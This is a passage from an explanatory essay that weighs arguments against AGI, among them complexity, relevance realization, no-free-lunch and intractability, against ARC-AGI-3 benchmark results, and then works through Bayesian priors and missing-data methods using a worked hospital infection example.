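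Landgrebe and Smith conclude that recorded conversations can never be a representative sample of future ones. They argue that a chatbot that learns from such recordings is bound to break down before long, and in ways no human would. They called the goal of a machine that converses spontaneously over a longer period "unreachable". Five years later chatbots do this daily, so the prediction looks wrong. A defender could cite the strange mistakes chatbots still make, but a prediction that a system will fail sooner or later is compatible with almost any failure rate. The changing variables are less of an obstacle for text than they may seem, because people describe new things with the same letters as old ones.

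Landgrebe and Smith also list the Earth's weather as a complex system. They correctly note that forecasts are never accurate over longer periods, and GenCast has the same limit. But its forecasts for the coming days are good enough to act on. So step 4 holds only if the model must be nearly exact, and the argument then depends on whether an AGI needs such a model.

The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, thinks it does not. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he distinguishes simulating a human ability from emulating it. A machine simulates an ability if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same internal steps. AI researchers mostly want simulation, and because human abilities vary widely, a machine only has to perform somewhere within the human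 range. Step 2 requires a copy of the brain, but equivalent function would be enough.

Rapaport also asks why the model has to predict so well. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't, and Rapaport would compare the total number of serious accidents instead. People also miss puns and freeze in emergencies. It is also doubtful that emulating a system requires predicting it. Any laptop can run rule 30, the cellular automaton that illustrates computational irreducibility, even though nobody knows a shortcut to its later rows.

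Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith's reply to the call for approximate models, which is that the results of an approximation "will deviate exponentially from reality". This is a serious problem for someone who has to predict a system a month ahead from a single observation. But a driver keeps looking at the road, and weather services restart their forecasts from new readings several times a day, so errors have less time to grow.

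Rapaport distinguishes the claim that no currently known method can model complex systems from the claim that no method could. Landgrebe and Smith's argument that such modelling is impossible depends on the second claim, but he finds evidence only for the first. The halting problem has been proved unsolvable, whereas for complex systems Landgrebe and Smith cite the failures of existing methods and the opinions of Feynman and Heisenberg. They also acknowledge in their 2021 paper that suitable methods may be developed if mathematics and physics are "fundamentally transformed". Rapaport compares their argument to saying that no ladder can reach the Moon, which is true but doesn't rule out reaching it by rocket.

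He has not shown that a rocket exists. In 2023 he thought that language models lacked any real ability to remember, reason or plan, and that AGI would require combining them with older, logic-based methods. His reply defends computation in general, and it shows that step 2 needs a better argument and step 4 needs a proof.

### Organisms that define their own problems

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) centre their argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization* on the gap between large and small worlds. They argue that living things meet cues that are scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and that an organism must pick out what matters before it can infer anything. Doing so turns an ill-defined problem into a defined one. They call this relevance realization and attribute it to every organism from bacteria to humans.

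What matters to an organism depends on its goals. Its most basic goal, which nobody assigned, comes from the way it exists. A cell must keep making its own parts or die, so food is good for it and poison is bad for it, whereas nothing is good or bad for a thermostat. Jaeger and colleagues hold that goals, possible actions and the opportunities an environment offers keep shaping one another, so nobody can specify any of them in advance of the rest. They think this mutual dependence prevents any algorithm from fully capturing the process. An algorithm works toward goals that people gave it, within a formal framework they built beforehand, so on their view it never encounters the problem of relevance.

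Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies this to language models. He argues that learning from data doesn't help because people still supply the objective, even when it is as broad as completing phrases. Everything the model can find is already in its data and instructions, so "the algorithm's model of the world is its world". Jaeger lists seven parts of general intelligence and says that only reasoning, problem solving and some learning can be properly formalised. He reserves common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and creating new representations for organisms.

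Some of this seems to follow from the definitions. A computer with a camera has a fixed input format, but the possible causes of what it records are not limited to a fixed list. The human optic nerve is also a fixed channel, with about a million fibres, and nobody concludes from this that people live in a small world. Jaeger and colleagues also say that algorithms can solve only problems that their rules encode "explicitly or implicitly". If "implicitly" covers whatever a system learns to do after its designers have finished, nothing a system did could be evidence against the claim.

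Rapaport's point about function also applies here, since a program might select the same facts as an organism without having anything at stake. Jaeger and colleagues allow that algorithms can simulate cognitive processes, and Jaeger expects them to outdo people at particular tasks. Their central claim is about what agency is, so a hospital could accept it and still have reason to buy the program. But Jaeger also says that algorithms cannot deal with ill-defined problems or reframe them, and researchers can test those claims because they are about performance.

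### A partial test with unfamiliar games

The closest thing to such a test is a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds benchmarks meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, released it in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, which objects matter and what counts as finishing a level. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals. The official scores come from private games designed to differ from the 25 public ones.

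The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of about ten people completed every level of each game it kept. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at about 48% on the public games.

The score also measures speed of learning, not just success. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of actions by the machine's number and squares the result, with a cap slightly above the human level:

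level score = min(1.15, human actions / machine actions)².

If a person takes 10 actions to finish a level and a machine takes 20, the machine scores 25% for that level; if it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the first level of a five-level game is worth only a fifteenth of the total. A machine that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as a person, would score around 0.5%.

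When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees at each turn. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.

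Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and summarises the older part of the record when it gets too long (compaction). OpenAI had explained in July that the official harness of the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. That harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 frames if each cell takes one character. With both settings changed, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra are consistent with it.

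The 62.7% score compares models under equal conditions, while the 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with the memory its makers designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness.

A harness can also bring in human framing, as the critics suspect. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that with a harness researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The researchers had themselves solved the problem of relevance for the games their strategies fitted. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, manages memory and is not specific to the games, according to ARC Prize.

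Astra's notes are more informative than the totals. On the standard harness, it had to decide what to record, and it noted details such as the turn number, the player's coordinates, whether the player was carrying anything and which way the player faced. In a separate trial that let it run code, ARC Prize watched it write a maze solver for one game, add rules for combat and then model moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This looks a lot like creating a representation and revising it when it no longer fits, which Jaeger had said algorithms could not do. On the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

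Practice may explain part of the score. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that leading models had absorbed material from the two earlier ARC tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' colour code without being told it. Testing on private games that differ from the public ones makes practice harder, but developers could still train a model on thousands of similar games. The games are also easier than many unfamiliar situations because nothing changes until the player acts, the rules are fixed and there is an ending. ARC Prize wrote in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the benchmark makes the same demands as real-world tasks. After Astra's result, it stressed that the benchmark does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and declined to call Astra an AGI. A hospital ward has no level counter to confirm a correct guess about the goal, although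 a program there can ask the staff what they want.

These results count against the claim that a program can only handle problems whose rules and goals someone has spelled out for it, at least where the world is simple and gives clear feedback. They don't settle whether Astra understands the games, since it could match human scores using a different method. Evidence on how people learn the games is only now becoming available. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a data set from October, records players thinking aloud as they work out the rules and goals of ARC-AGI-3. Earlier recordings of human play did not capture this reasoning.

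They also have no bearing on the argument about intrinsic goals. The prompt given to every model includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." Astra had to work out what counted as winning, but it was given the goal of winning, so Jaeger could accept a score of 99.9% without changing his account of agency. The benchmark could hardly test that account, because the human players also had an outside incentive. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed.

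## How prior assumptions settle what the data leave open

Even when everyone agrees on what a task is, past records don't determine which rule solves it. The hospital's 10,000 records fitted two rules that gave opposite advice, and they would fit many more. If each record has only 20 yes-or-no entries, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible records, and the hospital has seen at most 10,000 of them. Rules that agree on those can differ in any way on the remaining 1,038,576 or more, so at least 2^1,038,576 rules fit the hospital's data. More records would reduce this number, but it stays enormous until the hospital has seen nearly every possible record. The rule a learner picks therefore depends on its prior.

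### If every rule were equally likely

The best-known theorem on this subject is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. It shows that if every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one, every learner gets an average of 50% right on yes-or-no questions about inputs outside its training data.

A small case shows why. With three yes-or-no entries there are eight possible records. Suppose the hospital knows the correct answer for six of them. Four rules fit those six, one for each way of answering the remaining two:

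| True answers for the two unseen records | Correct answers if a learner predicts "yes, no" | Correct answers if a learner predicts "no, no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 1 | 0 |
| yes, no | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| no, no | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other prediction also averages one correct answer out of two, so a learner that uses the six known records does no better on average than one that ignores them or one that predicts the opposite of every pattern in them.

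The result depends on the assumption that all rules are equally likely, which makes each unseen answer a separate fair coin toss. Most rules drawn this way are also incompressible, by the same counting proof that applies to strings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, checked whether real data look like this. They proved that if the correct answers are random, a model that takes K bits to describe can shorten the list of answers by only about K bits, so almost nothing is saved once the model's own description is counted. They then trained neural networks on real tables and small photographs, compressed the networks, and added up the bits for the network, the decompression code and whatever the network failed to predict. For most of the data sets, the total was well below the length of a plain list of the answers, which would almost never happen if the answers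 were random.

Goldblum and colleagues also took tables on matters such as advertising clicks and flight delays, and turned each row into a picture with one column per pixel. They gave these pictures to a network designed for photographs, which works on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Nothing in the tables matched that assumption, but the network predicted well anyway. Goldblum and colleagues explain this almost entirely by a preference for simple rules, using a standard guarantee:

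true error ≤ error on the records + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

K is the length of the rule in bits, in a code chosen beforehand, n is the number of records, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 records and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.061, so the rule's error on future patients is at most about six percentage points above its error on the old ones. For a 5,000-bit rule, the term is 0.42 and the guarantee is nearly useless. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many rules the learner could have chosen, as long as short ones had most of the prior weight from the start, but it does require future patients to come from the same population as the old ones.

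Goldblum and colleagues conclude that no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about what machine learning can automate. They are right that the uniform assumption doesn't describe the data people collect. But the evidence for this comes from past data, and David Hume argued in the 18th century that nobody can justify inferences from past to future without circular reasoning. Expecting the next data set to be compressible too is such an inference, and doctors depend on this kind of inference as much as programs do. A preference for simplicity also leaves many choices open, since "temperature and blood count" and "temperature and ward" are both short rules.

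### The claim that human behaviour is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim about learning from examples of human behaviour. They accept that a fast program with human-like behaviour may exist, but argue that no feasible procedure could find it from such examples. This resembles the version of the compression claim that Aaronson credited to Gil Kalai, but van Rooij and colleagues say they have a proof.

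The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw error-free examples of situations paired with human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The engineer has to find a program of at most K bits that behaves like a human. The standard for success is very low. The method may fail most of the time, and the program only has to choose a behaviour that a human might show slightly more often than random choice would.

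The proof links this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We are given a source of examples and promised that either a short, fast program predicts every example correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no one has found one. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it on the examples several times, keep the best program it produced and test that program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and if it didn't, the second would. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe, Dr. Ingenia has no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues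 conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades can only be a "decoy" that deviates from human behaviour in a vast number of situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the argument starts with examples of human behaviour, but its proof needs a method that works on examples from any source a computer can sample quickly. Such sources include cryptographic functions, which are designed to be unpredictable. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is much more constrained. For example, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess.

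Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. None of the mathematics changes, so learning to label ImageNet should be intractable too, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. The same substitution would rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and a low standard to meet. But requiring the method to work on every source makes the task harder, and they haven't shown that the perfect data and low standard make up for this.

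One possible repair to the argument is that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the unlearnable functions after all. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They would use pen and paper, and if the data include their written working, the function may become much easier to learn. Leaving the working, or a secret key, out of the data would make the problem unlearnable again, but for an uninteresting reason.

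*Counting Arguments and AI*, by the blogger SE Gyges, groups this proof with the no-free-lunch theorem as an argument from the number of possibilities. Gyges attributes to van Rooij and colleagues a figure of about 10^270 possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation, but nearly all of these are nonsense that no speaker or program would ever produce. This description of the proof is loose, because the proof works by linking two problems and doesn't depend on that number. Gyges's comparison with a phone's autocorrect is a stronger objection. "Chance" in the proof means the share of all possible outputs that a human might produce, and for a sentence-long reply that share is close to zero because almost every string of letters is gibberish. Chatbots do far better than that, but van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems miss even this low standard, and that anyone who finds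 an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". Careful tests do find differences between AI and people, but a system can beat random strings with very little resemblance to a person.

Guerzhoy acknowledges that none of this proves human behaviour can be learned. Whether it can be learned depends on whether some learner has a prior that suits it, and a theorem about arbitrary data can't settle that.

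### Equal scores, different rules

Data can leave a choice open in practice as well as in theory. The standard demonstration is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues. They trained the same network on the same data many times, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The resulting versions scored almost identically on ordinary test data but differed on "stress tests", which imitate conditions that might arise in use. Image classifiers differed noticeably on distorted pictures, and so did networks for detecting diabetic eye disease when the pictures came from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

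This condition is called underspecification. Several rules fit the data but would act differently in new cases. An ordinary test doesn't reveal it, because the test patients come from the same population as the training patients and the rules agree on them. The hospital's two rules could both score 95% on held-out records and still disagree when a ward has an outbreak. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, the starting numbers determined which rule each network learned, and nobody had a reason to prefer one set of numbers to another. The networks date from 2020 and are small by current standards, but the same gap in the data would also leave several rules open to a larger network. Stress tests help by adding information that excludes some of the rules the original data allowed.

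### Bayes' rule at the hospital

Bayes' rule tells a learner how to combine a prior with data:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data).

P(hypothesis) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, and P(hypothesis | data) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(data | hypothesis) is the probability of seeing the data if the hypothesis is true. Dividing by P(data) makes the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

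Suppose the hospital starts admitting a new type of patient, and none of the first ten has the infection. It has to decide whether to treat the eleventh before any test results arrive. The observed rate is 0 out of 10, but taking this literally would mean never treating such patients, however deadly the infection. So two doctors each start with a prior over the infection rate r. A convenient family of priors for rates is the Beta distribution, in which Beta(a, b) gives each rate a weight proportional to

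r^(a−1) × (1 − r)^(b−1).

A Beta(a, b) prior for the infection rate has average a/(a + b). If k of n patients turn out to be infected, Bayes' rule gives Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so the prior acts like a + b earlier patients of whom a were infected. The probability that the next patient is infected is the average of the new distribution, (a + k)/(a + b + n).

The first doctor thinks the new patients are much like the others and chooses Beta(2, 18). The second suspects the new patients have weak immune systems and chooses Beta(4, 16).

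| Prior | Before any data | After 0 infections in 10 patients | After 10 infections in 210 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 18) | 2/20 = 0.100 | 2/30 = 0.067 | 12/230 = 0.052 |
| Beta(4, 16) | 4/20 = 0.200 | 4/30 = 0.133 | 14/230 = 0.061 |

The hospital's threshold for treatment is 0.1. After ten patients, the first doctor would withhold treatment from the eleventh and the second would give it, although they have the same ten records and the same loss table, and both calculated correctly. After 210 patients in total, both would withhold treatment. The gap between their estimates after n patients is 2/(20 + n), which falls from 0.067 after 10 patients to less than 0.009 after 210.

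Some starting assumption is unavoidable, and it matters most when data are scarce. Even Beta(1, 1), which gives every rate from 0 to 1 the same weight, implies that a new patient has a 50% chance of infection before any data are seen. Neither doctor would have accepted that. After ten uninfected patients, the estimate from this prior is 1/12, or 0.083, which is closer to the first doctor's estimate than to the second's.

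### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that could serve for any subject. It treats each hypothesis as a program and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L). A 20-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. To find the probability that the next digit in a string of zeros and ones is a 1, the learner takes every program whose output starts with the digits seen so far. It then divides the total weight of those that continue with a 1 by the total weight of those that continue with either digit.

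Hutter explains in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that these predictions converge to the true probabilities as long as some program can compute those probabilities, even if the learner doesn't know which one. Solomonoff also showed that, even over an endless sequence, the expected total of the learner's squared errors stays below a limit proportional to the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. At least for prediction, this comes close to a general answer to the objection that finite data leave the rule open.

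No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior. After reproducing the data, some programs keep running without printing another digit, and Turing's halting theorem means that no general method can tell whether they ever will. A computer can keep adding the weights of programs as they produce output, but it cannot determine how much weight is still missing. Hutter combined Solomonoff's prior with decision theory to define an ideal AI, which is uncomputable for the same reason. He then described a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Because there are roughly 2^l such programs, each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, which is as infeasible as Hibbard's search.

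Even the ideal version depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because the language affects how long each program is. In a language with a one-bit command for "look up the ward", the ward rule is shorter and so starts with an advantage. This hardly matters with 10,000 informative records, but with ten it could decide the answer.

### How priors enter working systems

A neural network's design has an effect somewhat similar to weighting programs by length, although nobody does this weighting when building the network. Goldblum and colleagues had an untrained version of GPT-2, an early language model, generate sequences of ten symbols using random parameters. Repetitive sequences came out far more often than they would by chance. They also gave the trained model GPT-3 number sequences that come from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability that GPT-3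 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, which is roughly how Solomonoff's prior behaves. The largest versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than the smallest did. The formulas used only addition, multiplication and whole-number division, so the experiment tested only a narrow sense of "simple".

Designers also build in more specific assumptions. A convolutional network, the usual type for images before about 2020, applies the same small filters across the whole image, so what it learns about a shadow in one corner of an X-ray carries over to the other corners. Such assumptions reduce the data a network needs when they are right, but can limit its performance when data are plentiful. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small convolutional network with a larger, more flexible one and penalised reliance on the larger. The combination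 did well on both small and large image collections, because the penalty mattered less as the data grew.

Pretraining is another source of priors. A hospital with 300 labelled X-rays would normally start from a network already trained on millions of other pictures and adjust it slightly. Where the 300 X-rays leave a choice open, the earlier pictures largely settle it. This adds a lot of useful information, but nobody can read the resulting prior from the network's parameters as they can with Beta(2, 18).

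Prior-data fitted networks make the prior explicit again, as a simulator that their designers write to generate artificial data sets. For the hospital, the simulator would draw an infection rate from Beta(2, 18) and generate eleven patients with that rate. The network would receive the first ten patients' results and predict the probability that the eleventh is infected. Among simulated hospitals with no infections in the first ten patients, the eleventh is infected 6.7% of the time. A network trained on millions of simulated hospitals will therefore learn to output about 0.067 for that input, the probability given by Bayes' rule. The long computation happens once, during training, and each later prediction takes a single pass through the network.

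TabPFN applies this method to tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described its second version in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). Their simulator draws a random diagram of causes and effects, fills a table with values that follow the diagram, and adds complications such as noise and missing entries. They trained the network on more than 100 million of these synthetic tables. A user then gives it a real table in which only some rows have known answers, and it predicts the rest without changing its parameters. To do this, the network alternates between comparing entries within a row and entries within a column.

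This version was meant for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In Hollmann and colleagues' classification tests, it took an average of 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. Ye, Liu and Chao (2025) confirmed in *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* that it predicts well on many kinds of table, but found it limited on those with very many rows, columns or categories. Prior Labs, founded by members of the TabPFN team, released TabPFN-2.5 in November 2025 for tables of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. TabICL, a 2025 model from a separate French team, was also trained on synthetic tables and can handle about 500,000 rows.

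Unlike a simulator, a language model has been trained on a great deal of medical text. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) prompted a language model to estimate the weights in a simple predictive formula and the uncertainty of each estimate. They repeated the request in many wordings and combined the answers into a prior. One task was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes, where each confirmed case takes a long time to collect. They estimate that the prior saved more than six months of collecting labels. It also gave better predictions than giving the language model the data and prompting it for answers directly.

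Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) had more mixed results in *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian statistics*. They asked three language models for priors about heart disease and the strength of concrete. All three got the direction of every effect right, such as the higher risk of heart disease in men. But when they gave fairly specific priors, these were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data. A language model's training data may also include descriptions of the data set used to test it, which would make its priors look better than they would be for a new type of patient.

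### When the prior is wrong

An overconfident prior can lead to bad decisions for a long time because it takes a lot of data to correct. Suppose a third doctor also expects an infection rate of 20%, but chooses Beta(400, 1600), as if 2,000 patients had already confirmed it. After 10 infections in 210 patients, this doctor's estimate is 410/2,210, or 0.186, and the advice is still to treat everyone. If infections continue at the same rate, the estimate will not drop below 0.1 until the hospital has seen about 3,800 patients. With Beta(4, 16), which has the same average, it would take about 39. If the true rate is 0.05, treating each patient costs the hospital 1, while not treating them would cost an average of 0.5.

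A prior that gives the true hypothesis no weight at all is worse, because multiplying zero by anything still gives zero. Suppose a program considers only two infection rates, 15% and 25%, and starts with equal weight on each. The true rate is 5%. After 10 infections in 210 patients, the odds in favour of 15% are

(0.15/0.25)^10 × (0.85/0.75)^200 ≈ 450 million to 1.

The program now assigns almost all its probability to a rate of 15%, three times the true rate, and more data will only increase that probability. The same records are about 78,000 times more probable under a rate of 5%, but the program's candidate rates didn't include it. Solomonoff's prior avoids this problem by giving some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, which also makes it uncomputable. TabPFN can have a milder form of the problem when a real table follows a pattern that its simulator seldom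 or never produces.

People can often detect such a failure by checking the program's predictions against what happened. At a rate of 15%, about 31 of 210 patients should be infected, and 10 or fewer infections would occur in only about two in a million such groups. A count that low is good evidence that the list of hypotheses is missing something. Bayes' rule doesn't supply the missing hypothesis, so someone has to propose one or give the program a wider set to search.

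## Missing inputs and what can be recovered

A program can have a good set of hypotheses and still lack a value it needs. Hospital records have many gaps because doctors order a test for only some patients, laboratories lose samples, and people decline to answer questions. The standard account of how the reasons for these gaps matter goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examined when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps.

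### Three reasons for a gap

Suppose the hospital wants to know how many of 1,000 patients have a high level of a blood marker. Every record includes whether the patient looked ill on arrival, but doctors ordered the blood test for 90% of those who looked ill and only 20% of the others.

| Appearance | Patients | High marker (true number) | Tested | High among the tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ill | 400 | 200 | 360 | 180 |
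| Does not look ill | 600 | 60 | 120 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 480 | 192 |

The true rate is 26%, but the rate among tested patients is 192/480, or 40%, because doctors mostly tested people who looked ill.

Let Y be the marker, X the patient's appearance, and R = 1 if the record contains a test result. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

- *Missing completely at random*: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). The chance of a test is the same for everyone, as when a laboratory drops tubes by accident.
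- *Missing at random*: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). The chance of a test depends on appearance, which is in the record, but among patients who look alike it does not depend on the marker.
- *Missing not at random*: P(R = 1 | X, Y) depends on Y even among patients with the same X. This happens if doctors also act on something they never write down, such as a grey complexion, that goes with a high marker.

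"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because doctors who test nine in ten patients who look ill are not choosing whom to test at random. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that statisticians have used the term inconsistently.

If appearance is the only thing that affected testing, the hospital can recover the true rate. The tested patients in each group are then representative of that group, so it can take the rate in each and weight it by the group's share of all patients:

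0.50 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.26.

In this case, a program that uses Bayes' rule can ignore the reasons for the gaps, provided that the parameters of the missing-data process are also "distinct", in Rubin's terms, from those it is estimating. This roughly means that knowing how doctors order tests would add no information about the marker.

### Why the records cannot show which case holds

The hospital can tell that its results are not missing completely at random, because testing rates of 90% and 20% are too far apart for chance. It cannot tell whether appearance explains everything. The evidence that would settle this is the results of the 520 untested patients, which are exactly what it lacks. All three of these situations would produce identical records:

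| What happened | High among 40 untested, ill-looking patients | High among 480 other untested patients | True overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only appearance mattered | 20 | 48 | 26% |
| Doctors also noticed unrecorded signs | 2 | 6 | 20% |
| The sickest patients refused the blood test | 30 | 240 | 46.2% |

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls the missing-at-random assumption "non-refutable" for this reason. He then asks what the data can establish without it. At one extreme none of the untested patients has a high marker, and at the other they all do, so

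P(high | tested) × P(tested) ≤ P(high) ≤ P(high | tested) × P(tested) + P(not tested).

For the hospital, the lower bound on the rate is 0.40 × 48% = 19.2%, and the upper bound is 19.2% + 52% = 71.2%. The width of this range is the share of patients without a test. The range would be just as wide with a million patients and the same percentages.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of the kind available would determine it exactly. The marker rate is identified if the results are missing at random. Without that assumption or a substitute, it isn't identified, and no algorithm can recover it. The objection that algorithms can't cope with incomplete data is right about quantities like this, but a doctor couldn't recover the rate from the same records either.

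There are useful positions between assuming nothing and assuming that appearance explains everything. Suppose the hospital is confident that any unrecorded signs doctors used made them more likely to test patients with high markers. Then in each group the rate among untested patients is at most the rate among tested ones, and the upper bound falls from 71.2% to 26%. A range from 19.2% to 26% may be narrow enough to decide, for example, how much of a drug to stock. But somebody could dispute the assumption, since the patients who refused blood tests would violate it. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

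The widest bounds can be useless in practice, as Jiang and Ding (2018) note in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*. In a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi, they look for extra information that would narrow the range.

### Deleting, filling in and weighting

Analysts have several standard ways to handle gaps, and the hospital's numbers show how each one works.

*Deletion* removes every record that has a gap. It gives 40% here, which is badly wrong, although the same records give the correct rate of 50% for patients who look ill. Deletion also wastes data. If each of a table's 20 columns is missing 5% of its values independently, only about 36% of the rows are complete.

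*Single imputation* fills each gap once. If the hospital fills every gap with the average of the recorded results, the overall rate stays at 40%. If it instead uses the most likely result given how the patient looks, all 480 untested patients who don't look ill get "not high", which misses the 48 among them whose marker is high. A better method is to draw each missing result at random, with a 50% chance of "high" for patients who look ill and a 10% chance for the others. This adds about 68 high results to the 192 on record, for a total of about 260.

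*Predicting missing values* (Van Buuren, 2026) explains that random draws can be better than best guesses for filling in missing data, because best guesses are averages, which cluster in the middle and remove the data's natural spread. Van Buuren simulated a measurement that the other columns predicted only weakly, with 10% of its true values above a certain cutoff. He then deleted half the values and filled them in both ways. With best guesses, only 3.9% to 5.4% of values were above the cutoff, depending on how he had deleted values. With random draws, 10.1% were. A hospital using best guesses to count patients above a danger level would have missed about half of them. Best guesses also raised the correlation with one of the other columns from 0.48 to 0.60. Their average squared error was half that of random draws, so researchers who rank methods by that error tend to pick the wrong one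 for estimating such percentages and correlations.

*Multiple imputation*, which Rubin also proposed, deals with another problem. Once the gaps are full, software treats invented values as real ones and overstates its confidence. So the analyst makes several completed copies of the table, say *m* of them, with different random draws in each. The draws should also reflect uncertainty about the rates themselves, since the 10% comes from just 120 tests. The analyst calculates the answer in each copy and averages the answers. The variance of the final estimate is

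W + (1 + 1/*m*) × B,

where W is the average variance that the software reports within a copy and B is the variance of the answers between copies. For the hospital, treating a completed table as real gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Adding the variation between copies raises it to just over 2.

Most tables have gaps in many columns at once. The usual approach is then *chained equations*, best known from the software package mice. It fills every gap with a rough guess, then predicts one column from all the others and redraws that column's missing values. It does the same for each of the other columns with gaps, and repeats the whole cycle several times.

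*Expectation-maximisation* (EM) estimates the rates without settling on particular values for the gaps, by alternating between two steps. Of the 600 patients who don't look ill, 120 had the test and 12 of those had a high result. Starting from a guess of 40%, the expectation step calculates that 192 of the 480 untested patients would have a high result. The maximisation step then re-estimates the rate from the recorded and expected numbers together, which gives (12 + 192)/600 = 34%. The next rounds give 29.2% and 25.4%, and after 26 rounds the estimate is within 0.1 percentage points of 10%. In this example 12/120 gives the answer directly, but EM also works for tables with scattered gaps, where no such shortcut exists.

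*Inverse-probability weighting* leaves the gaps alone and counts the complete records more than once. Doctors tested 90% of patients who looked ill, so each tested one stands for 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 patients. Each tested patient who didn't look ill stands for 1/0.2 = 5. The estimated number of high markers is

180/0.9 + 12/0.2 = 200 + 60 = 260.

The method becomes unstable when some patients are very unlikely to be tested. If doctors tested only 1% of the 600 patients who didn't look ill, each of the six results would count for 100 people, and a single high result would move the overall estimate by ten percentage points. If doctors tested none of them, no weighting could help.

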